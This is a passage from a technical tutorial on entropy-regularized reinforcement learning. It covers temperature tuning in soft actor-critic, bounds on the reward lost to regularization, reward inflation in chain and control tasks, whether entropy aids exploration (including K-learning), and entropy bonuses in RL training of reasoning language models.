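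The new constraint is closer to the old one than Zhan and colleagues suggest. The old one constrains only the average entropy across states, although they describe it as holding every state to the same entropy. If training batches contained states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them, and episodes never ended, the average discounted sum of entropies would equal the average entropy divided by 1 − γ, and the two constraints would be identical. The constraints differ mainly because the replay buffer contains states that older policies visited.

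Zhan and colleagues added their method to DSAC-T, a refined version of Duan and colleagues' distributional soft actor-critic, and called the result DSAC-E. Each score is the average over five runs of the best evaluation in the last tenth of training.

| Task | Action dimensions | Scaling factor k | Soft actor-critic | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17 | 20 | 9,336 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
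| Walker2d | 6 | 20 | 6,201 | 6,424 | 7,780 |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 6,427 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 2,483 | 3,660 | 3,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1 | 16,573 | 17,025 | 17,904 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 1 | 140 | 138 | 149 |

The algorithms performed about equally on two easier tasks. DSAC-E beat soft actor-critic by 34 percent on Humanoid and Ant, but some of that gain comes from DSAC-T, so DSAC-T is the fairer comparison. The clearest evidence is on Ant, where DSAC-E beat DSAC-T by 22 percent at the default scaling factor. The gain on Hopper is smaller than the spread between runs.

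On Humanoid and Walker2d, the gain depends partly on tuning. Zhan and colleagues raised k to 20 for these robots because they fall easily when they act too randomly. They also mention the number of action dimensions, but Walker2d has only six, fewer than Ant. On Humanoid, the tuned DSAC-E scored 16 percent more than the untuned DSAC-T, but the gap was only 9 percent when both used k = 20. With k = 1, DSAC-E scored 11,382, 5 percent more than DSAC-T. Raising k from 20 to 30 lowered DSAC-E's score to 11,747.

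A factor of 20 is also hard to interpret as a budget. It implies a target of −20 per dimension, or 20.7 nats of information, which would specify each command to within about a billionth of its range. While the policy's entropy stays above such a target, α keeps falling. The setting may therefore mostly serve to phase out the entropy term, in which case k does not act as a limit. *Mind Your Entropy* doesn't settle this, since its theoretical argument shows only that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper bound on the return.

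### Signs of a badly set temperature

When α is too high, the entropy stays near its maximum and the return stays flat, because the agent can hardly act on what it learns. In tasks that can end early, the agent may also learn to survive without doing the task. A simulated walker trained by Yu and colleagues did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting entropy bonuses until time ran out. It was slow to unlearn this even after α had become very small. A common starting value is α = 1. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* reports that a large starting value, combined with a loose limit on the policy's variance, sometimes makes training unstable.

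When α is too low, the return rises quickly and then stalls well below what other runs reach, while the entropy collapses. Pitis proves that lowering α never reduces the reward of the regularized optimum, so the harm comes from exploring too little during learning. A policy that must withstand large disturbances may also need a high α.

Automatic tuning can cause this problem by itself. Before the agent has found any reward, it has no reason to move its policy away from uniform, so the policy's entropy is above the target and α falls at every update. At the usual learning rate of 0.0003, α can drop from 1 to 0.1 in roughly ten thousand updates. *MINT* (2026) reports such a collapse on a version of Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, that rarely gives reward. The agent failed to learn, but the paper does not establish that the collapse was the cause. On a similar pole-balancing task where the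 agent did find reward, α settled between 0.06 and 0.10.

One remedy is to set a minimum value for α. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, keeps α from falling below 0.018. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) instead proposes pausing the automatic updates and using a constant α whenever performance fails to improve from one 100-step period to the next.

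Plotting α and the entropy per dimension together helps diagnose a bad temperature. If the entropy has settled at the target and α is stable, the constraint is working, and any remaining problem lies in the target or elsewhere. If α is still falling, the agent isn't using its whole information budget. Comparing α with the differences between Q-values also helps, since an action whose Q-value is higher by α is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the alternative.

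A policy can have low entropy because its commands are near their limits, even if its control isn't precise. The hyperbolic tangent that keeps commands between −1 and 1 compresses the noise near those limits. With a standard deviation of 0.3 before the compression, the entropy is about 0.13 for a command centered on zero and −2.4 for one centered near 0.96. An agent can therefore meet its entropy target by pushing its motors to their limits, and a histogram of its actions will show whether it does.

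The declared action limits need checking too. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, notes that some simulators set them far wider than any trained policy needs. Soft actor-critic then spreads its actions over the whole declared range and behaves erratically from the first iteration. The paper computes the limits from each joint's distance to its soft stops. Using the hard stops made performance worse.

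## Checking how far the regularized solution departs from the task

A designer who cares only about the task needs to know how much total reward the agent gives up to save information. The loss has an upper limit proportional to α, but in many problems the agent loses far less. Large losses occur mainly in tasks that can end and in tasks that demand precision.

### An upper limit on the lost reward

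Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and C(π) its expected discounted information cost, so that its free energy is J(π) − αC(π). Let π\* be a policy with the highest possible reward, and π_α the regularized optimum at temperature α. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the limit in one line:

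J(π\*) − α C(π\*) ≤ J(π_α) − α C(π_α) ≤ J(π_α)

The first inequality holds because π_α has the highest free energy, and the second because an information cost is never negative. Rearranging gives

J(π\*) − J(π_α) ≤ α C(π\*)

The agent therefore loses at most α times the information cost of the optimal policy. With a uniform reference over |A| actions, no policy costs more than ln|A| nats per step, and the discount weights of all steps add up to 1/(1−γ). The loss is then at most

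α ln|A| / (1−γ)

For the cleaning robot, with α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the limit on the loss is 1.39. The robot loses 0.34 if it starts at the dock and 0.13 if it starts on the floor. An agent that repeats the earlier three-action problem forever, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, loses 2.12 of a possible 10, and its limit is 5.49.

An agent with many actions can come closer to the limit. Suppose one of 300 actions gives a reward of 4 and the others give nothing. At α = 1, the agent picks the good action 15 percent of the time and loses an average of 3.38 in reward per decision, while the limit is ln 300 = 5.70.

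With continuous actions, the formula with ln|A| gives no finite bound, because a policy that always takes one exact action has an infinite information cost. The inequality with C(π\*) still gives one if some optimal policy can vary its actions slightly without losing reward. For example, if all actions within some tenth of the range are equally good, a policy that picks uniformly among them has an information cost of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

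At low temperatures the true loss shrinks much faster than α. In the three-action problem, the loss per decision is 0.0034 at α = 0.1 and 0.00002 at α = 0.05, so halving α cuts the loss by a factor of about 150 but only halves the limit. Müller and Cayci prove that in general, for small α, the loss falls roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action's Q-value and a suboptimal action's. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a power of 1/α.

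That power can be large because its exponent is the optimal policy's total information cost, which grows with the horizon. For the three-action problem with γ = 0.9, the exponential guarantee becomes tighter than the simple limit only below about α = 0.008. The guarantee explains why small temperatures do little harm, but designers can rarely use it to calculate the loss at the temperatures they choose in practice.

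### Lowering α never lowers the return

Pitis's result that the regularized optimum never earns less task reward at a lower temperature has a short proof. Take two temperatures α₁ < α₂, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature, which gives

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ α₁ [C(π₁) − C(π₂)]

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ α₂ [C(π₁) − C(π₂)]

Together, these inequalities imply that (α₂ − α₁)[C(π₁) − C(π₂)] ≥ 0, so π₁, the policy for the lower temperature, uses at least as much information as π₂. The right-hand side of the first inequality is then also nonnegative, so π₁ earns at least as much reward as π₂.

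The proof compares exact optima, so it doesn't cover an agent that is still learning. It also assumes the agent discounts information costs and rewards at the same rate and counts both over the whole future.

### Random errors and wrong preferences

Part of the loss comes from randomness alone, because the agent sometimes takes an action with a lower estimated value. A designer can remove this part after training by having the agent always take its most probable action. For a single decision with a uniform reference policy, this recovers the full reward at any temperature, because the Boltzmann policy gives higher probability to actions with higher reward.

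In multi-step tasks, the Q-values also include later information costs or entropy bonuses, and these can change which action ranks first. When they do, the most probable action is wrong for the original task, and removing the policy's randomness doesn't help.

### An agent that never finishes

Yu and colleagues show such a reversal in a chain of five nodes. The agent steps left or right, each step costs 0.05, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the last node. At α = 0.2, an agent that chooses its direction at random receives an entropy bonus of 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 per step. After the step cost, it gains 0.089 per step, so it never finishes.

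Suppose the agent starts at the first node and γ = 0.99. Under the entropy-regularized objective, wandering has a value of about 7.6, while walking straight to the end has a value of −0.20. The agent therefore wanders, and its task return is −5 instead of −0.20. This loss of 4.8 is within the general bound of 13.9, which is large because it covers episodes that never end. The incentive to wander disappears only when α falls below about 0.08.

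The KL form creates no such incentive, because a random choice has no information cost and earns no bonus. Every step lowers the free energy by at least 0.05, so the agent gains nothing by staying in the chain. Going straight to the end in four steps has an information cost of at most 4 ln 2 = 2.77 nats, so the agent loses at most 0.2 × 2.77 = 0.55 of reward.

| Agent in the chain, α = 0.2 | Average number of steps to the end |
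|---|---|
| Walks straight to the end | 4 |
| Regularized optimum, KL form | about 7 |
| Entropy bonus for the present choice only | about 8 |
| Tosses a coin at every node | 20 |
| Regularized optimum, entropy form | practically never arrives |

Yu and colleagues call the effect reward inflation, and their walker that did the splits is another example.

The KL form can distort a task in the opposite direction. Suppose a balancing robot receives a reward of 0.1 per step until it falls and needs 1 nat of information per step to stay upright. At α = 0.2, the penalty for balancing is 0.2 per step, so the robot does better by falling. In the entropy form, with commands between −1 and 1, the same policy has an entropy of ln 2 − 1 = −0.31 nats and a bonus of −0.06 per step, so the robot still gains by staying up. If the effort of balancing really is worth more than 0.1 per step, giving up is the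 right answer. Otherwise, the KL form makes the robot give up when it should balance.

The entropy form causes the same pessimism when the bonus is negative, as it is on average at the usual target entropy.

An incentive to prolong an episode is useful when the episode ends because the agent has failed. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that failure then carries an extra penalty, because the agent can't collect entropy afterwards. In their grid world with a cliff, the most probable path runs farther from the edge as α rises, and the agent takes longer to reach its target. A designer may want this margin of safety even though it lowers the reward.

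Their theory also shows that no finite penalty for failure makes the regularized policy completely safe, because every action keeps some probability. Above a certain finite penalty, however, the policy's most probable actions are the same as those of an agent that is forbidden to fail.

### Entropy in the critic, in the actor or in both

The chain problem arises because the critic adds future entropy bonuses to its estimates. Yu and colleagues therefore compared standard soft actor-critic with SACLite, which uses entropy only in the actor's loss, as A3C and PPO do. Another version, SACZero, keeps the bonus in the critic but shifts it so that its average is zero.

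Yu and colleagues found that SACLite performed at least as well as standard soft actor-critic on a large set of continuous-control tasks, and that its policies were at least comparably robust. They recommend using either SACLite or SACZero. Since the actor's entropy term is the same in all these versions, the results suggest that much of soft actor-critic's success comes from keeping the present choice random rather than from planning for future entropy.

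SACLite gives up Pitis's guarantee because it doesn't maximize any single objective over the whole future. Suppose an agent can stay outside a room for a reward of 1, or enter and choose among 300 actions, one with a reward of 0 and the rest with −10. With entropy only in the improvement step, at α = 2 the agent expects −6.7 inside, so it almost never enters and earns 0.84 on average. At α = 1.5 it chooses better inside and expects −2.8 there, so it enters more often and its average reward falls to 0.72. Lowering α much further brings the average reward back up toward 1.

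Shifting the bonus to an average of zero removes the incentive to wander in the chain, since a wandering agent would get no bonus on average and still lose 0.05 per step. But *Reward Centering* (2024), which studies subtracting the average from rewards in general, warns that doing this naively may alter a problem with episodes. The constant between the entropy and KL forms matters for the same reason when episodes can end.

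Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, keep the future entropy bonuses but discount them more steeply than rewards. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future entropy, each with its own discount factor. If the entropy discount factor is zero, only the entropy of the present choice counts toward the bonus, as in SACLite.

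The test used a small grid world where the shortest path to the goal takes 10 steps. The comparison agent added the entropy bonus to its reward, with the usual discount factor of 0.99. The table shows the average episode length after training.

| Temperature | Bonus added to reward | Separate critic, entropy discount 0.99 | Separate critic, entropy discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
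| 0.003 | 147.6 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.004 | 205.6 | 252.2 | 11.8 |

A small change in temperature turns an agent that walks straight to the goal into one that wanders for 148 steps. At that temperature, the wandering agent collects about 1.9 nats of entropy per step, which adds a bonus of only 0.006 per step. With a separate critic but no reduction in the discount factor, the wandering returns at a temperature of 0.004. The lower discount factor therefore does most to prevent it, by shortening the period over which bonuses add up.

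Choe and Kim then applied the method to 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark, training on 200 levels and testing on 100 new ones. Its average normalized score was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for PPO, which has a bonus for present entropy only. This is some evidence against dropping future entropy altogether, at least in games of this kind. On four simulated robots, the gain over PPO was modest.

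A version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions scored only 0.11. It did reasonably well in games where longer episodes bring higher scores, and failed in games where the agent can carry on indefinitely without earning anything. This pattern is consistent with reward inflation, but discrete soft actor-critic also has unstable value estimates, so inflation may not explain the whole gap.

### A target that takes precision

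A bonus can also reverse the agent's preferences when all episodes have the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* constructs a two-step problem with commands between −1 and 1. A negative first command leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a command between −0.1 and 0.1 brings a reward of 1, and any other brings −20. In the bad state, every command brings −1.

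An agent that maximizes reward goes to the good state and takes a command near zero. To do so, it has to hit a tenth of the range, which costs ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Acting in the bad state costs nothing. The reward gained by going to the good state is 2, so the soft agent prefers the bad state whenever

α × 2.30 > 2, that is, α > 0.87

At α = 1, the good state has value 1 − 2.30 = −1.30 in the KL form, and the bad state has value −1. The entropy form adds ln 2 to both values, so the bad state ranks higher in both forms. Switching to the KL form doesn't change the ranking here, although it does solve the problem in the chain.

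At α = 1, the exact regularized optimum goes to the bad state about 57 percent of the time and has an average reward of about −0.15, compared with 1 for the best policy. Soft actor-critic did worse, because its Gaussian actor has one peak and settled in the middle of the wrong half. A Gaussian also has to be narrower than the target to avoid the penalty of −20. The trained actor had a standard deviation of 0.027 in the good state, which gives it about 0.6 nats less entropy than spreading its commands evenly over the target. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned the correct policy.

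An agent that counts only the present entropy would go to the good state 88 percent of the time, since it would compare a reward of 1 there with −1 in the other state. An agent that also counts future entropy would choose differently only because its first decision accounts for how precise the next one must be.

Whether the soft agent fails in this problem depends on how hard it is for the robot to be precise. If the robot can place a command within a tenth of its range as easily as anywhere else, avoiding the good state is a mistake that loses up to 2 units of reward. If each nat of precision reduces the robot's net reward by 1 unit, perhaps through time or energy spent steadying itself, the good state leaves it worse off and the soft agent is right to avoid it. PPO's policy would then be the mistake, since PPO ignores that loss. The designer can't tell which case holds from the reward function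 alone, so the choice of α needs a justification based on the robot.

### Adding traps to any problem

The paper proves that a designer could build a similar trap into any problem with continuous actions. The designer chooses a state s and any distribution over its actions, however bad, then inserts an extra state between s and each state that can follow it. Each extra state has its own range of actions. Some of these lead to the original next state, and the rest end the episode in a new terminal state.

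The soft value of the inserted state is

α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α))

where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two sets of actions, and Q₁ and Q₂ are their values. By adjusting the widths and the reward for ending the episode, the designer can give each inserted state any soft value at all. The soft values determine the Boltzmann policy in s, so the designer can make that policy match the chosen distribution.

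Policies in the other original states do not change. Adding a suitable reward to the actions that lead onward makes up for the delay, so the best policy for task reward also stays the same. Repeating the construction in every state gives a problem in which the regularized optimum earns as little as the worst possible policy, while the best policy earns as much as before.

The limit on lost reward still holds, because the trap works by making the optimal policy require a lot of information. The KL-form agent gives up a reward of G only if the optimal policy uses at least G/α nats of information. In the toy problem, a loss of 2 at α = 0.2 would need 10 nats, so the target would have to cover only 1/22,000 of the range. A single command rarely needs such precision. But a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors that the agent controls separately, uses 10 nats in one step if each rotor's command has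 to fall within 8 percent of its range. A task that requires tight control of many motors over many steps can therefore contain such traps even if nobody put them there.

### Where entropy hurt and where it helped

The paper compared soft actor-critic at α = 0.2 with PPO on six control tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO did better on three tasks with realistic dynamics: keeping a fast wheeled vehicle on a path, flying a quadrotor along a line, and walking with a small four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic learned the quadrotor task quickly in a simplified model where the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to control all four rotors.

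To see why, the experimenters trained an additional critic on the same data, with no entropy in its target, and did not use it to choose actions. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this critic gave its highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, which is what PPO had learned to do. The soft critic preferred an action that took the vehicle farther off the path. The states beyond the path led to poor rewards whatever the agent did, so the agent could collect more entropy by acting randomly there while losing little reward.

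Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many ways, including how they reuse data, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy caused the failures. A modified version of soft actor-critic provides better evidence. In each state it compares the two critics on a sample of actions, and if they disagree strongly, the actor follows the critic without entropy. The table shows average returns and the spread between runs.

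| Task | Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | Automatic α | Entropy dropped where critics disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest: the modified version roughly halved the shortfall and varied much less between runs. On the vehicle, the improvement is about as large as the spread between runs. A similar change also helped soft Q-learning on both tasks. The rewards depend on distance from the target or path and, for the quadrotor, on tilt. They include no penalty for precise commands, so the soft agent's choices were mistakes by the standard of the task.

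Even a designer who doesn't want to change the algorithm can use the added critic to check whether the entropy bonus has reordered the actions in a given state. The return and the average entropy don't show this. Comparing the critics over all actions becomes impractical with many action dimensions, so the check works best on a few states where the agent is known to go wrong.

Soft actor-critic beat PPO on the other three tasks. In one, the agent had to get around a wall between it and the goal, which it could do in a single well-aimed step. Its reward grew as it approached the goal, with a penalty of 200 for hitting the wall and a bonus of 500 for reaching the goal. PPO's policy settled in front of the wall and became less random, so the agent stopped trying steps that would have taken it past either end. The soft critic's values led the agent toward the ends of the wall.

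On Acrobot, both agents swung the two-link arm up, but only soft actor-critic learned to keep it there. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the soft critic rated leaning forward highly in a state where the critic without entropy rated a more stable posture higher. Leaning forward was a poor choice given the robot's abilities at that point in training, but it led to a faster gait later. The modified version, which had helped on the vehicle and the quadrotor, did about as well as standard soft actor-critic on these three tasks. Because the critics also differed on Hopper, a difference between them is not enough to tell whether the entropy bonus is leading the agent into a trap or out of one.

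## Testing the claim that entropy regularization improves exploration

Soft actor-critic got around a wall that stopped PPO, which suggests that an entropy term helps an agent explore. But the term directly provides only one of the three things researchers mean by "explore".

### Three meanings of exploration

Random choice means the agent gives several actions substantial probability in its current state. Coverage means it visits many different states. Directed exploration means it seeks out the states and actions it knows least about, because what it learns there may improve its later choices.

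The entropy term measures how random the agent's choices are, and random choices don't guarantee coverage. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a long corridor. If it tosses a coin to choose left or right at each step, its entropy is as high as possible, but it visits only about 16 different cells because it keeps turning back. If it always walks to the right, its entropy is zero and it visits 101 cells. Under a uniform reference, the straight walk has an information cost of 100 ln 2 = 69 nats and the coin toss has none, so the free energy penalizes the policy with the better coverage. The future entropy in the soft value doesn't change this, because it attracts the agent to states that offer many acceptable actions, however often the agent has already visited them.

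The objective has no term for directed exploration. The Boltzmann policy treats the Q-values as known, so if two actions have the same estimated value and reference probability, the agent is equally likely to choose either, even if it has tried one a thousand times and the other never. The information cost doesn't direct exploration either, because it measures how far the agent's policy departs from its default, not how much the agent learns from the result.

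### A reward behind twenty correct moves

Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each of N steps and gets a reward only if it goes right every time. A policy that is still uniform succeeds with probability 2^−N, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a million for N = 20. At N = 50, an agent that played a thousand episodes per second would need about 36,000 years on average to succeed once.

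Until the agent has found the reward, its estimates for left and right are the same, so its Boltzmann policy chooses each with probability one half at every temperature. A small penalty for going right makes success less likely. If the penalty is 0.01 per move, an agent with α = 0.05 goes right 45 percent of the time and succeeds once in 8.6 million episodes. With α = 0.01, it goes right 27 percent of the time and succeeds once in 255 billion. Raising α brings the odds back toward one in a million but never above that.

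An agent needs knowledge to improve these odds. If it followed a reference policy inherited from a similar task that went right nine times in ten, it would succeed in 12 percent of episodes. Without such a reference, it could keep track of where it has been. If each move shifts it one column in the chosen direction, there are fewer than 250 combinations of step and column for N = 20. An agent that reached a new combination in every episode would find the reward within 250 episodes.

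### One unknown action

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that this failure follows from the way soft Q-learning represents the problem. They criticize a popular interpretation of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as statistical inference. Levine, whose tutorial popularized this interpretation, shows that the regularized problem is equivalent to exact inference when transitions are deterministic and to approximate inference when they are random. The inference concerns which actions are "optimal", so one might expect the resulting policy to reflect the agent's uncertainty about which action is best.

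A problem with a single decision, repeated many times, shows that entropy regularization doesn't improve exploration. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second action gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the unknown action once, then keep choosing it if it gives +2 or return to the safe action if it gives −2, having lost 3 units of reward relative to always choosing the safe one.

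A soft Q-learning agent replaces the unknown reward with its average, zero. With ten actions and α = 1, it then chooses the unknown action 3.9 percent of the time, although its prior gives this action a 50 percent chance of being the best. With α = 0.2, the rate falls to about once in 1,300 decisions. If the action gives +2, the agent loses a unit of reward every time it chooses something else.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by their regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knows the best action from the start. The best possible plan has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to the number of actions in the best case, when the policy is uniform, and typically grows exponentially at lower temperatures.

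They also tested the algorithms on DeepSea, a grid version of the chain in which moving right carries a small penalty. Soft Q-learning needed exponentially more time as the grid grew, while Thompson sampling performed well on large grids. The pattern held when neural networks replaced the tables of values.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2021) later compared algorithms over 100,000 episodes each. Soft Q-learning with α = 0.05 failed on every grid deeper than 14 steps, and ordinary Q-learning with a 10 percent chance of a random action failed beyond 6 steps. The Boltzmann policy therefore worked better than a fixed rate of random actions, but both methods needed exponentially more time as the grid grew.

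### Adding uncertainty to the values

The repair that O'Donoghue proposes, K-learning, keeps the Boltzmann policy and the soft Bellman equation but changes the values that go into them. If the agent is unsure of a value X, K-learning replaces it with

K = α ln E[exp(X/α)]

where E averages over the agent's beliefs. K is never below the average of X, and the gap widens with the agent's uncertainty. For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and variance s², K is μ + s²/(2α).

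The table applies both methods to the problem with one unknown action, with ten actions in total.

| α | Soft Q-learning: value of unknown action | Probability of trying it | K-learning: value of unknown action | Probability of trying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 8.3% | 0.39 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.9% | 1.33 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.07% | 1.86 | 89% |

As α falls, a soft Q-learning agent avoids the unknown action and a K-learning agent seeks it out. Once the K-learning agent has tried the action, the uncertainty disappears and K equals the true reward.

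In problems with many steps, the exact K is too hard to compute, so K-learning adds a bonus to each reward. The bonus is proportional to 1/(αn), where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The soft Bellman equation carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent learns to head for places it has not yet seen. On a 50-step DeepSea grid, a K-learning agent first reached the reward shortly after episode 300 and was collecting it consistently by episode 1,000. A soft Q-learning agent had not got halfway across the grid by then.

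The agent still maximizes its average K-value plus α times its entropy, but the exploration comes from the uncertainty in the K-values. The meaning of the temperature α also changes, since an α that falls because the agent has learned more is hard to read as the price of a limited resource. O'Donoghue's schedule lowers α roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so it falls by a factor of about seven between episode 100 and episode 10,000.

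O'Donoghue proves that the regret of K-learning, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, grows at most in proportion to

L^(3/2) √(SAT)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here L is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Because T is under the square root, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. The bound matches the best one known for Thompson sampling, again up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor of about √L.

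The proof needs several assumptions:

- States and actions are finite in number, and the agent keeps a table for all of them and estimates every transition probability.
- The problem comes from a prior distribution that the agent knows. If the agent's prior is wrong, the bound grows by a factor that depends on how wrong it is, and the guarantee fails if the agent has ruled out something that can happen.
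- Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's beliefs about different states and actions are independent, so experience in one state teaches it nothing about another.

The independence assumption excludes the generalization that neural networks rely on. The bound is also loose. For a 50-step grid with 50 columns and reward noise of standard deviation 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 12 million episodes, although the agent learned the task in a thousand.

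O'Donoghue and colleagues built a neural-network version that uses disagreement among 20 networks to represent the agent's uncertainty, and it also worked on large grids. They leave open how to extend the method to large, complex problems. They concede that soft Q-learning and its relatives are easy to implement with neural networks and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

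### When random actions reveal nothing

Random choice can help an agent learn only if its observations depend on its actions. In *Action-Space Entropy Regularization in Bayesian Markowitz*, Au (2026) solves a problem where they don't. An investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one whose average return is unknown, aiming to finish as close as possible to a target wealth. The investor sees the risky asset's price whether or not they hold any, and their trades don't move it, so they learn equally fast under every policy. If their belief about the average return starts with a variance of 1, the variance falls to one half after one unit of time.

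With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is a Gaussian distribution over positions. Its mean is the position the investor would take without the bonus, so the entropy term affects only the spread. That spread adds α/2 per unit of time to the expected squared distance from the target, and the investor learns nothing from it. The spread is widest when the investor's estimate of the return is furthest from zero, which is when the position is boldest. Greater uncertainty about the return makes the spread less sensitive to the estimate.

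Au notes that the result depends on the investor's actions being unable to influence the observations. In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so random choice does bring new information. The amount depends on the feedback the problem provides, which the entropy term doesn't account for.

### Where random actions are enough

Random actions can be enough to find a better solution when it is only one or two lucky actions away. Suppose a robot has settled on a command that earns a moderate reward, and a better range of commands begins 0.3 units away. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches that range about once in 740 steps, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 about once in 15. An entropy bonus can therefore make a large difference if it keeps the noise from shrinking too early. But if the robot needs five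 such jumps in a row, even the larger noise succeeds only once in about 750,000 attempts.

One lucky step was enough to get past the wall, and Hopper's faster gait suggests that random actions can also be enough in more realistic tasks.

*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, which trains robots from camera images, reports that adding an entropy term to the actor improved exploration and helped prevent the policy from settling too early on a poor solution, but it gives no figures for the effect. For a Gaussian policy, the entropy term adds a constant upward gradient to the logarithm of the noise level, so the noise shrinks only when the reward gradient toward less noise is larger. The paper also tests entropy in the critic, but recommends using it only in the actor, with the same noise level in every state, because this works well across tasks and is easier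 to tune.

The best-known evidence for an exploration benefit is an experiment in the first soft actor-critic paper, by Haarnoja and colleagues. They compared the algorithm with a variant that learns a deterministic policy, has no entropy term, and explores by adding noise of a fixed scale to its actions. Both versions used two critics. On the humanoid with 21 action dimensions, five runs of soft actor-critic gave similar results, while five runs of the variant differed widely.

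This is good evidence that entropy maximization stabilizes training, but weaker evidence that it improves exploration. The variant also took random actions, and Haarnoja and colleagues didn't measure which states either agent visited. The entropy term may have helped by making the values easier to learn, or by adapting the noise to each state. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy in both the actor and the critic, but SACLite drops it from the critic and still succeeds, which suggests that entropy in the actor matters more on common control tasks.

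### Entropy in training language models to reason

When developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, the entropy of the models' next-token choices usually falls steeply. Researchers call this entropy collapse and often treat it as a loss of exploration. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models and three training algorithms, without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance.

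The curve R = b − a exp(H) fits the relation between performance R and entropy H. On this curve, performance peaks at b − a, when entropy is zero. The fit doesn't show that adding entropy would raise this limit, because a model that has learned the right answer also has low entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the collapse in entropy to tokens that did better than expected, whose probability training raises. Some loss of entropy is therefore a result of learning.

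Direct tests of the entropy bonus have been discouraging. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without a bonus, varying the maximum length of its answers. A small bonus helped on short answers, but on competition mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus they tried lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 512 tokens, a bonus weight of 0.01 cut accuracy from 64.1% to practically zero.

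Their explanation is that errors compound over a sequence. If a bonus moves a share ε of the probability to unsuitable tokens at each step, the chance of T suitable tokens in a row is (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, this is 60 percent for 512 tokens and 1.7 percent for 4,096. This overstates the harm, because a model can sometimes recover from a bad token.

The uniform reference makes the problem worse. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a uniformly random choice has an entropy of 11.9 nats. At α = 0.01, a random answer of 512 tokens would receive a total bonus of 61, while a correct answer receives a reward of 1. PPO doesn't include future bonuses in the return, so this sum doesn't directly explain the collapse. But once the later tokens are mostly noise, no earlier token has much effect on the reward, and the bonus alone shapes the policy.

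Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reward entropy only among the most likely tokens, those that together hold 99 percent of the probability. In effect, this replaces the uniform reference over the whole vocabulary with a uniform reference over those tokens. The table compares the methods at a bonus weight of 0.001, except for KL-Cov, which has no entropy bonus and instead penalizes changes from the previous policy on the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy.

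| Accuracy (%) | PPO | Entropy bonus | KL-Cov | Entropy among likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.1 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Countdown, 7 billion parameters | 72.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 75.3 |

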